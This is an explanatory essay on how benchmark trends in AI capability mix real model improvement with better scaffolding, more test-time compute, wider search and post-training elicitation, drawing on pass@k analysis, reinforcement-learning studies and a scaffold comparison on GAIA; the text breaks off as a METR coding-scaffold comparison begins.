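# Separating real capability growth from better elicitation and wider search in AI trend data

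## What a capability trend records and what can move it

A capability trend is a series of test scores for AI systems, ordered by date, that people use to judge how fast the technology is improving. Most systems in these trends today run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and then produce text, code or computer commands. The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI companies, academics and independent research groups publish the results, and forecasters fit trend lines to them.

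Each point on the chart is usually labeled with the name of a model, but the score also depends on the software around the model, the money spent on each task, the resources available to the testers, and how many systems people tried before reporting the best one.

Suppose that the top score on some benchmark is 40% one year and 60% the next. Four quite different histories would produce the same two points:

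- A developer trained a better model. Testers ran it with the same software and the same spending per task, and it solved more.
- The model stayed the same, and somebody wrote better software around it, with clearer instructions, say, and a step that checks the work before handing it in.
- Model and software both stayed the same, but the testers paid for more tries. If a system has a 40% chance on every task and can recognise a correct answer when it has one, two independent tries give 1 − 0.6², or 64%.
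- The typical system did not improve at all. In the first year one team tested one system and got 40%. In the second year fifty teams tested systems whose scores scattered around the same 40% average, with a standard deviation of nine points. The best of fifty draws from a bell curve sits on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best reported score comes out near 60%.

Real trends can mix all four, and the headline number is the same whatever the mix.

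### The score as a function of its inputs

It helps to write the score down as a function:

S = f(M, H, C, A, T)

M is the model, a fixed set of trained weights, including the effects of any post-training (the later training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant) the developer applied before release. H is the scaffold, often called a harness, which is the program around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries. C is test-time compute, the tokens (fragments of words that the model reads and writes), attempts and money spent while the model works on a task. A is evaluator access, or what a tester may use, such as the public interface, the model's reasoning traces, fine-tuning, versions without refusals, and time. T is the task set, together with its environment and scoring rule.

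*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter version, B(M, H), for the score of model M under harness H. The longer form separates out compute and access, which the shorter one includes in the harness. It also covers the smaller settings described in *Why benchmarking is hard* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks and collects their results. Prompt wording and sampling parameters (which control how random the output is) belong under H, the execution environment and scoring under T, and the programming interface and the company hosting the model under A.

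The inputs interact, so the effect of changing one depends on the others. For example, an old model might score 40% in the old scaffold and 45% in a new one, while a new model scores 48% in the old scaffold and 60% in the new. Switching models adds 8 points in the old scaffold but 15 in the new one, because the new model makes better use of the new scaffold. So anyone estimating how much of the 20-point rise came from the model has to specify which scaffold they held fixed.

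Published trends nearly always name the model but are inconsistent in reporting other test conditions. Zhang and colleagues write that evaluators rarely disclose the scaffold and almost never hold it constant across comparisons. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that evaluate language models. It found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models (models that can work through a problem at length before answering) state whether reasoning was on or off, a setting that affects test-time compute. Only 18.4% of full texts give the date of the test. The audited papers come from applied fields such as medicine, law and education, so the rates may not carry over to leaderboards or developers' own reports.

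The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. Anthropic reported 65% for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus three points. It attributed the difference to evaluation settings but could not tell which ones, because evaluators often do not report their prompt and temperature (the main sampling parameter). The task set can also shrink without the benchmark's name changing. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in one coding benchmark because of infrastructure trouble, which left out problems worth 4.6 percentage points of the full score.

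The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) shows that fuller reporting is possible by listing scaffold, model, accuracy and cost together. One row, for example, lists HAL Generalist Agent, Claude Opus 4 High, 64.8% and $665.89. However, no leaderboard can show runs that nobody submitted.

### Agents, elicitation and the frontier

An agent is a model and a scaffold working together, taking actions in several steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that a test of "an agent" tests both. It also separates the agent's harness from the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks, records what happens and grades the results. Here, "scaffold" always means the agent's harness. A reference scaffold is one simple scaffold that testers keep unchanged across all models so that they can compare the scores.

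Elicitation is everything testers do to get a given model to perform as well as it can on a task. It includes prompting, tools, extra compute and sometimes fine-tuning, so it spans H, C and A. Some researchers would also count part of training as elicitation. How much elicitation to do depends on the purpose. For dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the standard at roughly the effort a motivated bad actor would make. It acknowledges that there is no clear boundary, since the model's performance can always be improved in some further way.

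The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model got on a test and the score it would have got with better elicitation. Nobody observes the best possible score, so in practice the gap is always measured against a particular better attempt, and the result is a lower bound on the full gap. Gringras and Salahshoor use a related phrase, "publication elicitation gap", for a different gap, the one between the systems a paper tested and the systems its readers take it to be about.

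A frontier curve, F(t), tracks the highest score S reported for any system by date t. Because the curve cannot fall, a record set by a lucky run stays until another system beats it, even if a repeat run scores three points lower. The maximum also grows with the number of entries, as with the fifty teams above. A rise in the best reported result caused by making more attempts, or by trying more systems or problems, is called a search effect.

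### Pass@k

The usual measure of what repeated attempts buy is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula applies to one task at a time. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems on which a single sample from OpenAI's early Codex model passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, an average of 36%. With ten attempts at each problem, the probabilities rise to almost 1, 0.84 and 0.05, and the average to 63%. Putting the 36% average into the formula would give 99%, which is far too high, because extra attempts help little on a task that the model almost never solves.

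There is a second trap when p itself is an estimate. Chen and colleagues draw n attempts per task, with n at least as large as k, count the c that succeed, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include no success. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, this gives a pass@5 of 0.78. Plugging the observed rate of 0.2 into the simpler formula gives 0.67, and on average that shortcut comes out too low.

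Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of k samples. A system that has to choose for itself will usually do worse. A workable distinction is to count extra attempts as test-time compute when the system selects one of its own attempts before grading, and to count the gain as a search effect when a person or a leaderboard selects the best result after grading.

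### The measures and their units

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair software. Each of its 500 problems comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. Each problem is worth 0.2 percentage points. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, after finding signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training, and faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 hard problems it audited. The faulty problems account for about 16 points of the scale, so small differences near the top are hard to interpret. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but after a later audit it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are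 broken too.

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a computer's command line and a job to finish, such as compiling a program or training a model. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with an instruction, a sealed-off software environment, a set of tests and a worked solution (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026, *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*). One task is therefore worth about 1.1 percentage points, although leaderboard scores are generally averages over several passes through the set. The reference scaffold, Terminus 2, gives the model only a terminal session, but entrants may use other scaffolds. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* leaderboard keeps only the result from the best-scoring scaffold for each model version, so every entry includes a small search effect.

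*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tests general assistants on 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious in practice, each with one short correct answer. One asks for the enrolment figure of a particular clinical trial, as listed on a government website. The questions fall into three levels of difficulty, based roughly on the number of steps and tools a person needs, and human respondents get 92% right. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* uses the public validation set of 165 questions, so each question is worth 0.6 percentage points.

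The time horizon has a unit that is easier to picture. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, records how long human experts take on a set of mostly software tasks and then has agents attempt the same tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fit a curve for each agent,

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls off with length, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which equals one half at zero. The horizon h is thus the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance. A horizon of two hours means two hours of human work, whatever time the agent itself takes. Trends in it run on a logarithmic scale, so the natural unit is a doubling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds two cautions that bear on the reading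 of a point. Staff choose a suitable scaffold for each model on a small set of development tasks, so H can change from one point to the next. And METR has warned since May 2026 that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single scale of model ability that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, using a statistical model borrowed from educational testing. Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so scores are meaningful only relative to one another. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, going from 145 to 150 raises the expected score from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 48% to 72% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI.

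The index reflects some of the choice of C as well as M. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as thinking effort.

### Who needs the split

A forecaster who extends a trend assumes that the mix of inputs behind it will continue. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month, reached between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If part of a past slope came from a tenfold increase in spending per task, continuing that slope requires another tenfold increase. Gains from wider search shrink even faster. In the example of the fifty teams, going from one team to fifty added 20 points, but another fiftyfold increase, to 2,500 teams, would add only about 11.

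The main worry for a risk assessor is a score that is too low, because many developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to measured capabilities. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out, a technique discovered after release can reveal that a weakly elicited model was released with inadequate safeguards. The source of a rise in scores also matters because better weights affect only the new model, whereas a better scaffold may improve models already in use, including open-weight models that cannot be recalled.

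Someone choosing a model is buying a working agent at a price. Zhang and colleagues argue that this buyer's reading of a benchmark score is the only one that is well defined as it stands, because it credits the model and its scaffold together. The published pair still has to resemble the buyer's own. Epoch AI suggests using a standardised scaffold to compare models and the leading commercial products to find out what the frontier can do. A buyer who needs the same job done every day should also ask for the probability that all k attempts succeed, which Anthropic writes as pass^k. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time gets three out of three only 42% of the time.

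## Deciding what counts as a change in the model

A forecaster, a risk assessor and a buyer may each need a different trend line from the same test results. The lines differ most on reinforcement learning, which developers apply after a model has learned from text. Researchers dispute whether it gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones easier to elicit.

### Three quantities to track

In the earlier example, the old model scores 40% in the old scaffold and 45% in the new one, while the new model scores 48% and 60%.

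Reference-scaffold progress is the change in score when the model changes and everything else stays the same, f(M₂, H, C, A, T) − f(M₁, H, C, A, T). In the example it is 8 or 15 points, depending on which scaffold is the reference. It shows whether newer weights do better under equal conditions. It misses any ability that the reference scaffold cannot bring out, and it can favour a model trained in a similar scaffold.

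Best-system progress is the rise in the frontier curve, F(t). If the new model and the new scaffold arrived together, the rise is 20 points. This measure suits a buyer, or a forecaster interested in effects on the world, because it tracks what people could get done with the best system available at each date. It does not separate the causes of the rise, which can include extra spending and any search effect.

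Ceiling progress is the rise in the best score that ideal elicitation could get out of a model:

U(M) = max f(M, H, C, A, T), taken over all H, C and A

A risk assessor needs this quantity, but as with the elicitation gap, testing can only give a lower bound. The example shows only that the old model's ceiling is at least 45% and the new model's is at least 60%. The ceiling may not have risen by 15 points, or at all, because some untried scaffold might take the old model to 60% as well.

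The ceiling also has to be defined for a given budget. With unlimited attempts it would be 100% for every model, because even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the absolute ceiling "an increasingly elusive target". They suggest asking what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time, which is a question with a definite answer.

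### What reinforcement learning does to a base model

Developers first pretrain a base model to predict text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model then attempts many problems, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes outputs like the right ones more likely and outputs like the wrong ones less likely. Single-attempt scores often rise a lot. The model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may now reliably solve problems it used to solve one time in fifty.

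Either way, the trained weights are a new model under the definition used here, so reference-scaffold and best-system progress count the whole gain, but ceiling progress may not. If the base model could already solve the problems one time in fifty, its ceiling was already high, and the training worked more like elicitation. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes the same distinction, using "elicitation" for making already reachable behaviour more reliable and "creation" for expanding what the model can reach. The name of the training method does not determine which of the two happened.

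Yue and colleagues tested this by giving base models and versions trained with reinforcement learning the same prompts and up to 1,024 attempts per problem in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. The figures below come from one training run on a 7-billion-parameter model and show the percentage of olympiad-level mathematics problems solved.

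| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Held-out problems, 1 attempt | Held-out problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On held-out problems, single-attempt success nearly tripled while success within 256 attempts fell by five points. A trend chart would show a large jump if based on one attempt per problem, but a slight decline if based on 256.

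The overlap between the solved problems supports the same conclusion. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, which uses the written reasoning of a stronger model, scored well above the base model at every number of attempts, so some kinds of post-training do seem to expand the range of problems a model can solve.

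### Replies and later experiments

One reply is that the mathematics and coding problems in these tests were too familiar. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled for this by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then improved single-attempt scores within that range but did not change pass@128. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42%, provided that the reinforcement learning used training problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the base model could do reliably. An answer counted only if every reasoning step was correct, so lucky guesses cannot explain the gain. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but because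 the models had only 100 million parameters, it is weak evidence about how often that happens in commercial models.

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a similar case with mazes. A model that reads images solved none of the mazes that required at least five steps and two turns, even with 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes.

Another reply is that researchers stop training too early. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who blame the negative results on runs of only a few hundred steps and report that longer training reached new kinds of solution. Yao and colleagues explain how this could happen. Suppose a model has a common method that works fairly well, a rare one that works better, and a common one that fails. Early training shifts probability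 from the failing method to the common one that works, and barely affects the rare one because the model almost never tries it. Once the model uses the working common method almost every time, an occasional success with the rare method earns an above-average reward, and the model begins to use it more often.

They demonstrated this in a toy simulation with three possible actions. In their experiments on real models, the training method made a large difference. With 256 attempts at the 30 AIME problems of 2025, a base model solved 14, and it still solved 14 after a standard form of reinforcement learning. It solved 20 after training with a variant that learned only from worse-than-average attempts.

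More training steps did not help in every setup. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a model on its practice problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@256 on two harder benchmarks fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, while pass@1 rose by less than half a point. Their run had 140 steps, so it does not rule out a recovery much later.

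Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue mainly that the average hides both gains and losses. The base model failed 265 of 976 held-out problems in all 256 attempts. After two passes, the trained model had solved 70 of those at least once. By the end it still solved 38, but it had lost 152 problems that the base model could solve. They attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve, which narrows the range of solutions it tries. When they restricted training to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. With no correct attempts to reinforce, the training could only make wrong answers less likely, leaving more probability for other answers.

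Most of the 70 gains are weakly supported. If a model's chance of solving a problem is the same in two rounds of 256 attempts and exactly one attempt succeeds, that success has a 50% chance of falling in the second round. If five attempts succeed, the chance that all five fall in the second round is only 3%, and 3 of the 70 problems met that standard. The losses are better supported, since 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five successes under the base model.

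Agents might gain more, because they can learn to combine steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions with a search tool. On questions that need two searches in sequence, such as the nationality of a certain film's director, the number solved within 64 attempts rose from 77 to 81 out of 100. The trained model solved five problems that the base model had missed and missed one that it had solved, and a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time by chance. The evidence that reinforcement learning beat imitation is stronger. A copy of the model trained on worked examples for the same practice questions solved only 73, and the reinforcement-trained model beat it on nine problems and lost on one. Zhai and colleagues call this an expansion of capability, but when they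 analysed the mechanism, they found that training shifted probability towards strategies that the base model already had.

By late 2026 much of the literature had stopped looking for a single answer. Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the base model's starting state, and recommends measuring two things before training: how often the model produces a complete solution, and how reliably it performs the separate skills a solution requires. If both are high, reinforcement learning amplifies what the model can already do. If the skills are present but complete solutions are rare, the model has to learn to combine them. If the skills are missing too, it probably needs other training first. In Qu's experiments on small models, some that had mastered every separate skill still learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never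 produced a complete solution and so never earned a reward. A modest number of worked examples showing how to combine the skills fixed this.

### What success at high k can prove

If a model repeatedly succeeds within a feasible number of attempts, it can already produce correct answers, and anyone who can recognise them could extract them. A risk assessor can treat this as a lower bound on the model's maximum capability. It does not show that the model could pick out the right answer unaided.

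The answers also have to be hard to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing has a 64% chance of hitting any given answer within 1,024 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes. They found at least one valid solution for five out of six of the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved. Guessing is a much bigger problem on multiple-choice tests. Yao and colleagues report a pass@256 of 100% for a base model on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, but random choice would do as well. The same model scored 90.6% after standard reinforcement learning, more likely because it kept repeating the same wrong option than because it had forgotten anything.

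Failure at high k is weaker evidence than success. If a model fails all 256 attempts at a problem, its success rate could still be as high as 1.2% per attempt, at the usual 95% confidence level. More failed attempts would lower that limit but never bring it to zero. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, unless the sampling settings cut off the unlikely ones. If a new ability had to be something that was previously impossible, almost nothing would qualify, so the dispute is about how many attempts are reasonable.

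The number of attempts a base model needs grows quickly with the length of the task. If a job has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the job about once in a million attempts, and would need about three million attempts for a 95% chance of one success. Training that raises the success rate on the whole job to one in two may have only reweighted existing behaviour, but the ability is new for any practical purpose.

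This is a good reason to keep counting released post-training as part of the model. Trend data should also record each release's base model, since several releases can share one, and should report scores for both a single attempt and many attempts. If only the single-attempt score rises between two releases on the same base, the developer has probably made existing ability more reliable. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they cannot show how the largest commercial training runs divide between the two effects.

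### Gains from outside the model

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use "non-model gains" for improvements that come from neither pretraining nor standard post-training, and they distinguish three sources of these gains.

Inference gain comes from using more computation (C in the earlier notation) while the model works on a task. One cited example is DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

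Systems gain comes from what people build around the model, such as tools, prompts and teams of agents. Most of it belongs under H. Google's Big Sleep, for instance, connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw in software. The category also includes fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, which changes the weights. In trend data, it is best to list a fine-tuned version as a separate model if somebody releases it, and to count the fine-tuning as elicitation if a tester does it to learn what the original can do.

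Asset gain comes from restricted resources that the developer and testers do not have, such as classified data or specialised hardware. It fits under A, although testers can rarely measure it. For example, a model's score on a public benchmark gives them almost no information about what it could do with a government's unpublished list of software flaws.

These gains still depend on the model, as scaffold gains did in the earlier example. Extra computation did little for earlier language models, but reinforcement learning made later ones much better at using it. Goemans and colleagues also expect future gains from robot bodies, from the combined effects of many deployed systems, and from models that keep learning after release. Continual learning would undermine the distinction between changes in the model and other sources of gains, which assumes that a model is a fixed set of weights.

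### Is there a large unused reserve?

If non-model gains take little effort and people keep finding them, released models may already have much more ability than anyone has measured. People who believe this point out that most of GPT-3's known uses were discovered after its release. Companies put far more work into the next model than into studying the last one, and prompting and scaffolding techniques keep improving. On this view, three years from now people will know how to get much more out of today's models, so safety thresholds based on today's measurements may trigger too late.

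Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that the reserve has probably shrunk or held steady since GPT-4. Developers now run reinforcement learning on a large scale, which should bring out most of the easily reached ability on the kinds of task it covers. Models may be less well elicited on messy real-world tasks, where success is hard to check. Greenblatt proposes a rough upper bound for those tasks by assuming that, with better elicitation, the model could do as well on them as on the tasks it was trained for. Spending very heavily on each task might give current models the abilities of models 6 to 12 months away, but the cost would be impractical. Greenblatt makes an exception for help with biological weapons, where determined elicitation might still add a lot.

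The results from Yue and colleagues fit this reply quite well. On their held-out problems, the gap between one attempt and 256 was 59 points for the base model and 36 after training. Reinforcement learning had narrowed this gap by more than a third, mostly by raising the single-attempt score. However, the remaining gap is still large, and these were mathematics problems much like the ones in training. Greenblatt's bound for untidy tasks also depends on how well skill transfers between the two kinds of task, which nobody has measured well. Much better methods could remain undiscovered even if developers' current ones are a reasonable use of computation.

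The two sides could settle part of this disagreement by testing whether a model from 12 or 18 months ago, with the best current elicitation, can match today's models. If reinforcement learning mainly brought out abilities that models already had, some of the faster improvement among reasoning models could be a one-time gain.

### Training compute and software are a different split

Many accounts of AI progress divide it into training compute and software. That division resembles the one between model and elicitation, but training compute and software both change the model. As a post in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter explains, software progress in this sense means needing less training compute to reach the same capability, thanks to better algorithms or data. Researchers multiply the efficiency gain by the actual compute to get "effective compute". If a developer uses four times as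 much compute and its software is three times as efficient, effective compute has grown twelvefold. This measure doesn't include changes in the scaffold or in spending per task.

Changes in scaffolding can distort estimates of software efficiency. Suppose a newer model uses four times as much compute as an older one, and software has become three times as efficient, so effective compute has risen 12-fold. Testers also give the newer model a better scaffold, which raises its score as much as another doubling of effective compute would. An analyst who overlooks the scaffold would infer a 24-fold rise, divide by the fourfold increase in compute, and report that software had become six times as efficient.

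Published estimates vary widely even without this problem. Epoch AI's post lists four studies based mostly on pretraining. Two estimate software progress at about 3× a year, one at 6× (10× and 20× by other methods), and one at a median of 16×. Each estimate is very uncertain. For example, one of the 3× estimates has a 95% interval from 1.5× to 64×. The post's author guesses about 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and says the guess might change from day to day.

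The spread has several causes. Developers often do not disclose training compute, and there is too little public data on post-training compute to fit a trend. Some methods compare only a handful of models, which can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain over a year gives a 5¹²-fold, or 244-million-fold, improvement. Other methods assume that all companies have equally good software at any given time. A critic of that assumption has calculated that true growth could be up to nine times slower than one such study found.

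Compute and software also interact, much as models and scaffolds do. In experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which the post discusses, a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10¹⁵ operations of training compute, and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the gains that seem to come from a steady flow of new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones that help more as training runs get larger. Better data probably accounts for much of the rest.

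Forecasters can express a scaffold's benefit as the extra training compute that would have had the same effect, but this only changes the unit of measurement. They could know exactly how much progress came from compute and how much from software, and still not know how much of a benchmark gain came from the model.

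## Comparing scaffolds on the same model

The most direct way to find out what a scaffold contributes is to run the same model in several scaffolds and compare the scores. Repeating this with several models shows how much the scaffold's contribution depends on the model.

### Setting up the comparison

Zhang and colleagues recommend, as a minimum, testing two models with each of two scaffolds, using the same task order, execution environment, scoring script, model settings and stopping rules throughout. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, also holds constant the software that serves the model, the context window (how much text the model can take in at once), the time limit and the random seeds. Prompts, tool formats and retry rules stay as each scaffold's developer released them, because they are part of what the comparison is testing.

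Whether to equalise the tools depends on the question. A buyer choosing between products wants each scaffold tested with its own tools. Someone asking whether a planning step helps needs to give every scaffold the same tools, or they may credit the planning step with gains that came from a better web browser.

Evaluators should run each combination of model and scaffold more than once. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which scores from ten reruns of an unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to six points. Many published scaffold gains are smaller than that and come from a single run.

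Testers can estimate the remaining uncertainty with a bootstrap. If the test has 86 questions, they draw 86 of them at random with replacement, so some questions appear more than once and others drop out. They recompute the difference between scaffolds on the drawn questions and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. All attempts at a question have to stay together in the draw, because three attempts at one question carry less information than single attempts at three questions. Each draw must also use the same questions for every scaffold, so that an unusually hard set lowers all the scores.

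The usual summary is the gap between the best and worst scaffold for each model. This gap is biased upward because it cannot be negative and it grows with the number of scaffolds, just as the best of fifty teams beat the average team in the earlier example. Its confidence interval will almost never include zero, even if all the scaffolds are equally good, so testers should also compare particular pairs of scaffolds.

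### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, applied this design in June to the general-assistant questions of GAIA, after registering the hypotheses and the analysis plan in advance. The three scaffolds were:

- ReAct, a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and decides what to do next.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the same model plays three roles. One writes a plan, one carries it out with tools, and one checks the answer and can send it back.
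- Planner-then-executor, in which the model first writes a plan without using any tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

Starace ran each scaffold with three Anthropic models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, from smallest to largest), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The design included three attempts at each of 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, for a total of 6,255 runs across all models and scaffolds. Of these, 5,907 finished without an error. A software fault that affected only the Anthropic models caused most of the failures. The table shows the percentage of Level 2 runs that gave the right answer. The first four columns of figures exclude the runs that hit the fault, and the last column shows the gap if those runs count as failures.

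| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap | Gap with faulty runs as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

A 28-point gap is big enough to mislead someone reading a trend. Suppose a chart showed Sonnet at 52%, tested in ReAct, followed by Opus at 84%, tested in Planner-Actor-Rater. The rise is 31 points, but changing only the model would have added 3.5 points in ReAct or 9.3 in Planner-Actor-Rater. At least 22 of the 31 points therefore depended on the change of scaffold.

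The extra points did not come from extra activity. On Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt across the models, Planner-Actor-Rater 9 and planner-then-executor 6. Opus used about 314,000 tokens per attempt with both ReAct and Planner-Actor-Rater.

The six-point gap between GPT-5.5's scaffolds may be due to chance. The confidence interval for the difference between each pair of scaffolds includes zero. Judging by the width of those intervals, three equally good scaffolds would show a gap of about four points by chance.

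Starace predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. This held for the Anthropic models on Level 1, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus after excluding faulty runs. It failed on Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap of all. Starace offers two explanations that the data cannot separate. A more capable model may lose more from a poor scaffold because it has more ability to lose, or strong models may have no room to improve on the easy questions.

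The effect of the scaffold differs significantly between models (p < 0.0001), and the table shows that even its direction can change. Planner-then-executor was Gemini's best scaffold and Haiku's worst. Starace had also expected this scaffold to do especially well on questions with attached files. It did not, but only 16 questions had documents attached.

### How firm is the 28-point gap?

The software fault began partway through the experiment, when Anthropic's API started returning an error code that the company's own software library could not read. Starace patched the library, but 314 runs still ended early. All were in the two planning scaffolds, which used a different web tool from ReAct.

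Of Opus's 258 attempts at Level 2 questions in Planner-Actor-Rater, 180 were right and 43 hit the fault. Counting those 43 as failures gives a score of 70% and a gap of 14 points. Leaving them out gives 84% and a gap of 28, and counting them as successes gives 86% and a gap of 31. The gap is therefore between 14 and 31 points, before allowing for chance.

Leaving out the faulty runs assumes that they were no harder than the rest. They may well have been, because the fault tended to occur after the testing software had trimmed older material from the conversation, which happens in long attempts. Counting them all as failures, however, attributes a broken connection to the scaffold. None of Opus's first attempts hit the fault, so comparing only first attempts would avoid the problem but discard two thirds of the data.

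The difference in tools is a more serious problem. Starace had planned to give all three scaffolds the same tools, but ReAct had a web browser that it operated page by page, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effects of planning and of different tools.

The two planning scaffolds did have identical tools, and the difference between them on Level 2 was 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus. On this cleaner comparison the failed prediction looks much better, at least within the Anthropic family. The difference was 11 points for Gemini and 4 for GPT-5.5, and of these two only Gemini's was clearly more than chance. The experiment is good evidence that how the work is organised can matter a lot for some models, but it cannot show how much of Opus's 28 points came from planning.

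Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to control costs, although the plan had been to leave it on. A model that reasons before it acts may already do much of what a separate planning step does. If so, the gaps would shrink with reasoning on, which is the setting most developers use for hard tasks. The gaps could also grow, if reasoning helps the model use a rater's criticism. Settling this would require repeating the experiment with reasoning on.

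### METR's test of commercial coding scaffolds

In February 2026, METR published a comparison that points to the opposite conclusion. Critics had suspected that METR's time horizon estimates were too low because it used its own simple scaffolds, while AI companies had invested heavily in engineering products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR therefore measured Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its existing measurements.

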